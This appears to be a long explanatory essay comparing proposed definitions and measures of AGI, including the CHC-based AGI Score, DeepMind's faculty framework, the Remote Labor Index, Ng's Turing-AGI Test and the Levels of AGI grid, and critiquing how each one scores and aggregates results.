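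## General intelligence as a profile of human mental abilities

Legg, Hutter and Chollet each tried to fit general intelligence into one formula. Psychologists who test people have instead spent a century working out how many separate mental abilities there are and how they relate to each other. Their work suggests another way to define AGI, as a machine that has every ability on the psychologists' list. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed such a definition in *A Definition of AGI*. They took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

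### Where the list comes from

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single hidden quantity, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one common component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

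Factor analysis is the family of statistical methods that psychologists use to find such components. Suppose that a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and picture puzzles. The two verbal tests have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and so do the two reasoning tests. Every verbal test has a correlation of 0.4 with every reasoning test. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

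Principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, finds the combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. In this example, that combination is the sum of the four test scores, which captures (1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4, or 62.5%, of the variation. The next best combination is the verbal scores minus the reasoning scores, which captures (1 + 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4) / 4, or 22.5%. These people therefore differ mostly in their overall level, and then in whether they are better with words or with puzzles. The remaining 15% comes from differences between the two tests in each pair.

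Real studies use many more tests and find many more groups. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on new problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they have already learned. In 1993 John Carroll published a survey of factor-analytic studies and arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory keeps this arrangement. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) puts the number of narrow abilities in the dozens and notes that nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

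Correlations between test scores don't settle what *g* is. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that any test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Later psychologists suggested that abilities help each other grow during childhood. Either mechanism would produce a positive manifold without a single underlying general ability. CHC theory is therefore best read as a description of which human test scores go together. It explains much less about why they do, which matters to anyone who wants to apply it to a machine.

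### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* defines an AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each of them. This standard is meant to reflect what one educated person can do, rather than the combined expertise of all educated people. The definition leaves out physical skills, and it also leaves out economic value because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions.

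The team explains that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Full marks require, among other things, competition-level algebra, multivariate calculus and a place in the top 10% on abstract puzzles, so most graduates would presumably fall short in at least one area.

The test has ten parts, each worth 10%.

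| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the critical points of a function of two variables | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Pick out the three nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
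| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3% | 3% |
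| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The team divides each 10% into smaller portions with their own pass marks. Science is worth 2% and is measured by the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American pupils take for university credit. A system earns 1% for a top grade in one of these subjects and the full 2% for top grades in two, so it can get full marks for science without knowing any biology.

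Induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, is worth 4%. The team tests it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. It keeps two private sets of these puzzles and presents each in pictures and in words. For each format, a system gets 0% if it does worse than the average person, 1% if it falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 2% if it reaches the 90th percentile.

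Adaptation counts for a further 1%, and the team tests it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns from feedback whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. A system needs fewer than 15 errors to earn the point, and GPT-5 did not earn it. This is the part of the battery closest to ARC-AGI-3, so learning an unfamiliar task from feedback, which is Chollet's whole definition, counts for only about 1% of this one.

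The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, the figure Fourati uses, and the latest version gives 57%. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score measures one model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of 2026.

The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so in principle anyone can produce a newer score. A grader can make up new questions for each task or use the best benchmark available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also means that two graders can give the same system different scores. The team accepts this and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. That approach is fine for a research discussion but much less suitable for a contract.

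### 90% with no memory

Suppose that a system gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing long-term memories. Its score is 9 × 10% = 90%, so it appears close to general intelligence. But it would forget each conversation afterward, so it could not learn a colleague's preferences or get better at a job.

*A Definition of AGI* uses this example. It acknowledges that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" and that the total could be misleading, and it recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total. It also compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power. That comparison is hard to reconcile with adding up the parts, since an engine without a fuel pump does not run, even if its nine other components are perfect.

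One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so the forgetful system drops from 90% to nothing. Fourati's proposal covers both of these rules and everything between them. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it uses the generalized mean

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

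The exponent $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. If $p$ keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati calculates the whole curve from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$ and takes its average height as the final score.

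| Rule | Nine perfect scores and a zero | GPT-5, from Fourati |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | 90% | 58% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 81% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the curve | about 36% | 24% |

The 16% in the last column depends entirely on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. A billionth would have given about 8%. The average over the curve is less sensitive to this choice, but a system with one true zero can never reach 50% on it, because half of the curve is at zero.

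The choice of rule also affects which improvements matter most to the overall score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a score of 30% on memory storage. On the latest figures, this would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from zero to about 54%. A developer who wanted to raise the geometric mean would work on memory first. That seems better than an incentive to keep improving abilities that are already strong.

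Fourati's other evidence is weaker because it compares percentages from different tests, which have no common scale. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to the model's 24% than to 58%, and the roughly 6% that GPT-4 scored on a hard reasoning benchmark is close to GPT-4's 7%. If the ARC Prize Foundation had made its puzzles a little easier, the agreement would have vanished without any change in GPT-5.

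The idea that one severe weakness rules out general intelligence also has a problem. A well-educated adult who has been blind from birth would presumably score zero on visual processing. The ordinary average would lower that person's overall score by 10%, which is already odd for a test of whether a mind is general, and the geometric mean would reduce it to zero. Fourati could answer that blind people compensate with touch and hearing, but then the test should measure what the system can get done, and the strict rules are meant to penalise compensation.

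It is also unclear how far down the strictness should apply, since each of the ten scores is itself a sum of smaller ones. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning with a geometric mean and gets 19% or 5%, depending on whether the parts keep their weights. The score falls so far because GPT-5 got a zero on card sorting. Applied at every level, the rule would fail anyone who did badly on a single narrow test.

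A system scores 100% under any of these rules only if it scores 100% on every ability. The argument therefore undermines the use of 57% as a measure of progress toward AGI, but not the definition of AGI itself.

### Old exam questions and famous films

Some of the sample questions are easier to answer than they look. To test visual working memory, *A Definition of AGI* suggests showing a system a film of up to three hours and then asking questions about it. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper gave four of these questions to a DeepSeek model as text, without the films or web search.

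The model did respectably. It correctly answered a question about the height of a character in *Avengers: Infinity War* in two of three attempts, but failed all three attempts at a question about *Wicked*. It assumed the wrong film for a *Star Wars* question, then corrected itself when the commenter clarified. It recognised that the frightening scene in *The Adventures of Mark Twain* involved Satan, but got the animal wrong every time. The commenter also complained that many of the sample questions came from practice exams about a decade old, which are almost certainly in the models' training data.

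The team has answers to both complaints, though the answer about films is incomplete. A system that cannot process the film gets no credit, so a text-only model could not have earned the point by guessing. But a model that accepts video could still answer from what it has read about a famous film, and the grader would credit its visual memory. Using a home video that nobody has written about would avoid this problem.

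The paper makes most of the exam pass marks conditional on checks for memorisation. It tells graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and says that solving the printed examples is not enough. This is the right policy, and drawing Raven's puzzles from a private set follows it well. Whether a score can be trusted then depends on how carefully the grader carried out the checks, which the score does not show.

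### Do human categories fit machines?

A more fundamental objection is that CHC theory describes people. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test because human abilities are correlated. A child who does well on Raven's puzzles will probably do well at school. Nobody can assume the same about a language model, which may solve the puzzles and still lose track of its task.

The team largely concedes this. It points out that fluid reasoning strongly predicts people's results on other tests, but that this "does not necessarily hold for AI systems", so it gives every ability the same weight. It treats all ten abilities as worth having and tests each one directly instead of inferring it from the others. On that reading, the paper does not need the correlations found in humans, and CHC theory serves as a checklist to avoid leaving out an ability such as hearing.

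Equal weights are not entirely neutral, because each ability's share of the score depends on how the list is divided. Memory accounts for three of the ten abilities. If storage and retrieval counted as one ability, with each supplying half of its score, the test would have nine parts and GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 61% without any change in the model.

Factor analysis also misses abilities that everyone has, which matters more for machines than for people. It works on differences between test-takers. If everyone gets full marks on a test, the scores do not vary and cannot correlate with anything, so the ability behind them does not show up as a factor. Psychologists have little reason to put such a test in an IQ battery anyway. But a machine may lack abilities that practically every adult has. For example, an adult who thinks that a requested change will ruin a piece of work usually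 says so before making the change.

This may explain why people who use AI every day often feel that the ten categories leave something out. Todd cites the 57% in *Do we already have AGI?*, but his own list of weaknesses differs from the battery's. It includes playing a Pokémon game over several days, doing novel research and leading a company. Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly reply that most educated adults cannot lead a company either, and that they set out to measure human-level ability, not expertise. That reply does not apply to Pokémon, which is a children's game. Planning counts for 1% of the battery, which tests it with exercises such as arranging a trip to three cities. Nothing in the battery requires a system to keep a project going for days.

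A related difficulty is deciding what belongs to the system. *A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for common techniques that use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Developers may paste a whole project into a model's working memory because the model cannot store it permanently, or connect it to a search engine because it misremembers facts. The team regards these as workarounds, and it disables search and other external tools for some tasks, such as the commonsense questions. Yet it tested GPT-5 in a mode that can write out its reasoning before answering, which arguably also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, as people do with pencil and paper. Without a rule for telling a workaround from an ability, the test might give a future system zero for memory even if it worked well with a filing system.

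### Do AI scores share a common factor?

Researchers can check whether AI abilities are correlated by treating models as the people taking tests and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer did this with 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities rather than the number of abilities someone has. In that sense, the AGI Score does not measure general intelligence.

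Krakauer's data have large gaps, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on new ones. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare. All 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82, so AI models show a positive manifold like Spearman's. For 19 models, he had complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single component, which he calls *G*, accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores, compared with 40–60% in people.

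Much of this common factor could reflect progress, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. A group of children aged 5 to 15 would likewise show a huge common factor, because the older ones are better at every test. Krakauer therefore estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose over time and removed the trend. All the correlations stayed positive, and *G* still accounted for 77% of the variance. He also cites an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found that a common factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models. They described it as achievement rather than intelligence, since it looked more like learned knowledge than fluid reasoning.

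The "fall" in Krakauer's title calls for caution. *G* accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months. Krakauer thinks that developers had stopped using the same approach and begun to specialise. This is plausible, but seven models is a tiny sample, and the drop could have another explanation. By 2024 many models were close to full marks on the easier benchmarks, so chance played a larger part in the small differences that remained, which also lowers correlations. For the period after September 2024, he had only four models. *G* fell to 64% on four benchmarks, and a second factor seemed to appear, but he says that the data cannot confirm it.

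Krakauer also argues that, apart from *G*, the models gain in one skill at the expense of another. After he subtracted this common factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This result follows mostly from the arithmetic. *G* is almost exactly the plain average of the five benchmarks, so after it is subtracted, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit elsewhere. Five quantities of equal spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests some grouping by type of task.

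These findings are less reassuring for the AGI Score than a *G* of 77% or 90% might suggest. A strong common factor means that models which do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others, but they could still all be bad at something. None of Krakauer's five core benchmarks tests hearing, vision or long-term memory. Adding a memory test would not have helped if every model scored zero on it, because identical scores cannot correlate with anything. Factor analysis therefore misses abilities that no model has, as well as those that all people have.

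### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own list of mental abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They criticize earlier attempts, including the AGI Score, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. Shane Legg, a member of the group, had argued in 2007 for a single scale that covers every possible agent.

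They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

Burnell and colleagues drew this list from experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, rather than mainly from correlations between healthy people's scores. This avoids part of the blind spot, because studies of patients can reveal an ability that everyone else takes for granted by showing what happens when it is gone. These sources probably help explain why the list has separate entries for metacognition and attention but not for mathematics.

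| Choice | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| Tasks | Published examples and existing tests, plus some private puzzles | Private tasks that an independent party has checked |
| Result | Ten scores and a total | Ten percentiles and no total |
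| Speed | One of the ten abilities | Measured separately, because it also depends on hardware |
| Tools | Disabled for some tasks | Part of the system, with the same tools for people |
| Models scored | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None |

A large sample of people and the AI system do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's percentile for each faculty is the share of people it outperforms. The percentiles are not combined into a total, so high scores on other faculties can't hide a zero for memory. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.

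Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding requirement. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are correlated, so the real number is higher, but most people would still fall short on at least one faculty. A system could therefore miss this standard and still have a more even profile than the typical person in the sample. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, and say that even this would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

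The two proposals differ most sharply on tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole product, including whatever its developers built in, since outsiders often cannot separate the parts and nobody uses them separately. They define memory as how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. A model with a good note-taking system could do well on that definition and still get zero for storage from a grader who considers the notes a workaround. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet, so evaluators must decide which tools to allow for each task.

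The paper proposing the ten faculties has no more proof than Hendrycks and his co-authors that human categories suit machines. It calls the idea that a general system needs these faculties a hypothesis, and says researchers still have to show how each one affects performance on real tasks. It also expects AI to develop abilities that fit nowhere on the list. Text is already an awkward case, because a person takes it in through the eyes or fingers and a language model receives it directly. The paper therefore requires an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

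The larger gap is that most of the tests do not exist. The published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues judge existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public and so open to contamination. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to fill what they identified as the worst gaps in testing, which were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with $200,000 in prizes. Half was for the two best entries in each of the five areas, at $10,000 apiece, and half was for the four best entries overall.

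## Matching people: which people, which tasks, what pass mark

The psychologists' lists contain abilities that ought to make a system useful. A more direct approach is to give the machine the work that people do for a living. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI this way, by "most economically valuable work", but the idea is about ten years older than OpenAI.

### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs, which includes financial examiner, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, geographer and marriage counselor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?*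 (2013) ranks this test as harder than one in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied that this is what human-level AI means: "After all, humans do all of those things." But no one person does all of them, so a system could be more versatile than anyone who has ever lived and still do only a small fraction of the jobs on the list. The test also needs a rule that one system must do every job, because otherwise a thousand specialised programs could pass it together without any of them being general.

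The share of work a machine can do depends on how one counts. Suppose an economy has 70 cleaners who earn $20,000 each and 30 programmers who earn $100,000 each. A machine that can only write programs can do half of the occupations, 30% of the jobs and 68% of the work by wages. If wages measure value, it would therefore do "most economically valuable work", even though it could do none of the work of 70 of the 100 workers.

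OpenAI's wording also raises the standard from acceptable performance to outperforming humans. It does not specify whether physical work counts. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company meant work at a computer.

Morris and colleagues like that economic value offers a possible way to measure AGI, but they see two problems. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. And a system produces economic value only once someone uses it, so a law against AI doctors could stop a system from qualifying as AGI even if it was an excellent doctor. They would rather define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not people allow it to be used.

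### The Remote Labor Index

Neither Nilsson's proposal nor OpenAI's definition comes with a set of tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, supplies one for freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers, mostly bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and added some projects from elsewhere. They published 10 of the 240 projects that remained after checking and cleaning, and kept the other 230 private.

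Each project consists of a written brief, any files the worker needs, and the professional's finished work. In one project, the worker makes a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, the worker makes a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

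The AI agent gets the brief and the files and hands in its own version. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The AI's automation rate is the percentage of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They used overall judgments instead, which are more subjective, though the evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Almost everything failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI systems' work becomes more complex.

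The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Many of the failures were crude, including corrupted files and a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for simple charts. Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects were worth, or 1.2%, which is about half its rate by number of projects.

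| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose from one project in 40 to about two in five in thirteen months.

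Better testing conditions probably explain some of the earlier rise. The agents originally had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that by mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision.

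These changes cannot explain everything, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% and GPT-5.5 only 6.3% with the same kind of support. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but it also cost more to run.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators, who are expensive, with an AI agent. After some tuning on older models, the automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it handed in was crude and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice this, and the AI agents of the time were not good at using such software.

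### What the index leaves out

Upwork, the website where Mazeika and colleagues recruited the freelancers, divides its work into 64 categories, and the index covers 23. It excludes work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), work done in a team, and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). It also excludes work that evaluators cannot easily inspect in a web browser, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system could score 100% and still be worse than people at the excluded work.

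The need to inspect the results also tilts the index toward video, design and other visual work. Brand and Burnham compare it with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark whose 1,320 tasks, drawn from 44 occupations, mostly involve research and writing. In GDPval, too, experts compare AI work with a professional's. In February 2026 the best AI system matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. Both benchmarks consist of economically valuable work at a computer, so someone who took OpenAI's definition literally could have cited GDPval to argue that AGI had arrived, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it was still far off.

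Brand and Burnham doubt that even a perfect score on either benchmark would mean that AI could take over whole jobs. In the benchmark tasks, the worker gets complete instructions at the start and hands in the result once. In an office, people have to find out what the client wants, deal with irrelevant files and respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs the way AI has changed programming, with people spending less time on the work itself and more on delegating and checking it.

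Some later evidence supports their view. In November 2026, the same month Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The index may, however, make AI look worse than it is in one respect. Its human baseline is one professional's finished work, which counts as a success by definition. Nobody has measured how often a second professional would match it. The freelancers chose which samples to offer, and presumably left out their worst work. A second freelancer would also have to work from the written brief without asking the client questions. If second freelancers matched the original 70% of the time, human level on this test would be 70%, and a score of 41.3% would be more than half of that.

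Even a complete index of current jobs might not measure general intelligence. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but unlike those people, they could not learn other jobs. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI is different, because a system that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible, but most of the argument depends on ruling out overfitting, which means learning the particular test rather than the general skill. A list of existing jobs cannot easily reveal overfitting, so a better check is to give the system a job that its developers did not expect.

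### The Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a test of this kind, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, does several days of work designed by a judge, using a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

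The subject of Ng's test does not know in advance what the work will be. Ng thinks that developers end up tuning their models to any published set of questions, at least indirectly, and that a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He wanted to keep the freedom that Turing gave the interrogator but drop the deception. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran a version of Turing's game, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, which is not a useful skill for an employee.

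The test also covers some skills that the Remote Labor Index leaves out, because a call-centre operator has to talk to people, ask questions and improve with practice.

A commenter on DeepLearning.AI's forum, discussing the company's newsletter, *The Batch*, objected that no judge can design a truly new task. For example, call-centre software has menus and buttons like any other software, and the training manual is in ordinary language. A language model has been trained on many examples of both, so it could pass by recombining familiar patterns instead of learning on the job. The commenter still thought such a system would be very valuable.

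If the objection is that the system is not really intelligent, it would apply to new employees too. They also rely on what they know about menus and manuals, and nobody concludes that they have not learned the job. The objection is stronger against Ng's claim that an undisclosed task measures generality, because a judge cannot remember everything in a model's training data and may wrongly think a task is new. Chollet avoided some of this problem by building puzzles from a few basic ideas, but his puzzles are not much like work.

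Ng also does not specify how many jobs a system has to do. He considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a few days of work in a call centre are weak evidence of that. Using many judges and many jobs would give much stronger evidence, but someone would have to decide which jobs to include and how many the system may fail. Each job would also need a skilled human for comparison, and it would no longer be a surprise once the developers had seen it.

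### The Levels of AGI grid

Nilsson set the pass mark at acceptable work, OpenAI at better work than humans do, and Ng at work as good as a skilled human's. Morris and colleagues decided that AGI did not need a single pass mark. They compared their approach to the standard levels of driving automation, which let people discuss partly self-driving cars without first agreeing on what a self-driving car is.

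The grid in "Levels of AGI" rates a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid's examples date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
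| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

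Morris and colleagues assign a general system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, they judged the leading language models already Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated the models Emerging AGI.

Several rival definitions of AGI fit on the grid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGIs because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues place that claim at the Emerging level and OpenAI's definition at the Exceptional level. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can therefore agree on a system's level and disagree only about which level counts as AGI.

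The percentiles are hard to interpret because the comparison group changes with the task. For English writing, the group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. For a rare skill, it is a small group of specialists. If only 5% of adults can prepare a company's tax return, the median member of that group is at the 97.5th percentile of all adults. So compared with all adults, "Competent" performance is about average for a common skill and exceptional for a rare one. If many of the tasks are specialised, no human is Competent at most tasks.

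Morris and colleagues do not apply the rule consistently. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw. It might have ranked much lower in that group, because it often drew people with the wrong number of fingers.

At the top level, a sample of people cannot show that a system is better than all humans, because someone outside the sample might do better still. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI to match the best person in their sample, but they used the 99th percentile for their highest profile instead because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

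Morris and colleagues also did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system has to pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are also bad at some things. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, but they did not build one. So the grid provides useful terms, but it is not enough to determine whether a particular system is a Competent AGI.

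### One system, two groups, four pass marks

An invented example shows how much the missing details matter. Suppose a system does five office tasks, and anyone with the skill for a task does it better than anyone without it. The third column compares the system only with people who have the skill, and the last column compares it with all adults.

| Task | Adults with the skill | Percentile among them | Percentile among all adults |
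|---|---|---|---|
| Write a press release | 30% | 70 | 91 |
| Prepare a company's tax return | 5% | 60 | 98 |
| Translate a contract | 2% | 55 | 99 |
| Plan a week of shifts | 60% | 30 | 58 |
| Retouch a photograph | 10% | 20 | 92 |

The system's work is the same in both columns, but it looks mediocre in one and outstanding in the other. Whether it passes depends on the pass mark as well as the group:

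| Pass mark | Against people with the skill | Against all adults |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile on most tasks | Pass (3 of 5) | Pass (5 of 5) |
| 50th percentile on every task | Fail (3 of 5) | Pass (5 of 5) |
| 90th percentile on most tasks | Fail (0 of 5) | Pass (4 of 5) |
| 90th percentile on every task | Fail (0 of 5) | Fail (4 of 5) |

The choice of tasks matters too. Without shift planning, the one task on the list that most adults can do, the system would pass every test against all adults, including the last. Comparison with the whole population is lenient on rare skills, because most people have never learned them, and strictest on things that nearly everyone can do.

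At Google DeepMind, Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults as their comparison group, and Burnell and colleagues a broad sample of adults. Both teams describe the result as a comparison with human ability, as do Hendrycks and his co-authors, who use a "well-educated adult".

### Grading generality

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but argue that generality also comes in degrees. Regulators need to know how general a system is, because a specialised system can cause trouble in one industry while a broad one can cause it in many at once. They propose six levels:

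| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

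The criticism seems right. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be wider or narrower. With only two columns, a system that can do a third of office work may be classified the same way as one that can do nearly all of it.

The new scale is still too coarse to separate ChatGPT-3.5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both get G.3, although Sonnet could use tools and carry out much longer tasks, differences that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record on separate scales. To tell G.3 from G.4, someone has to count the domains of human thought and check whether the system has mastered more than half. A system that excels at mathematics gains one domain if mathematics is counted as a whole, but three if algebra, geometry and statistics are counted separately.

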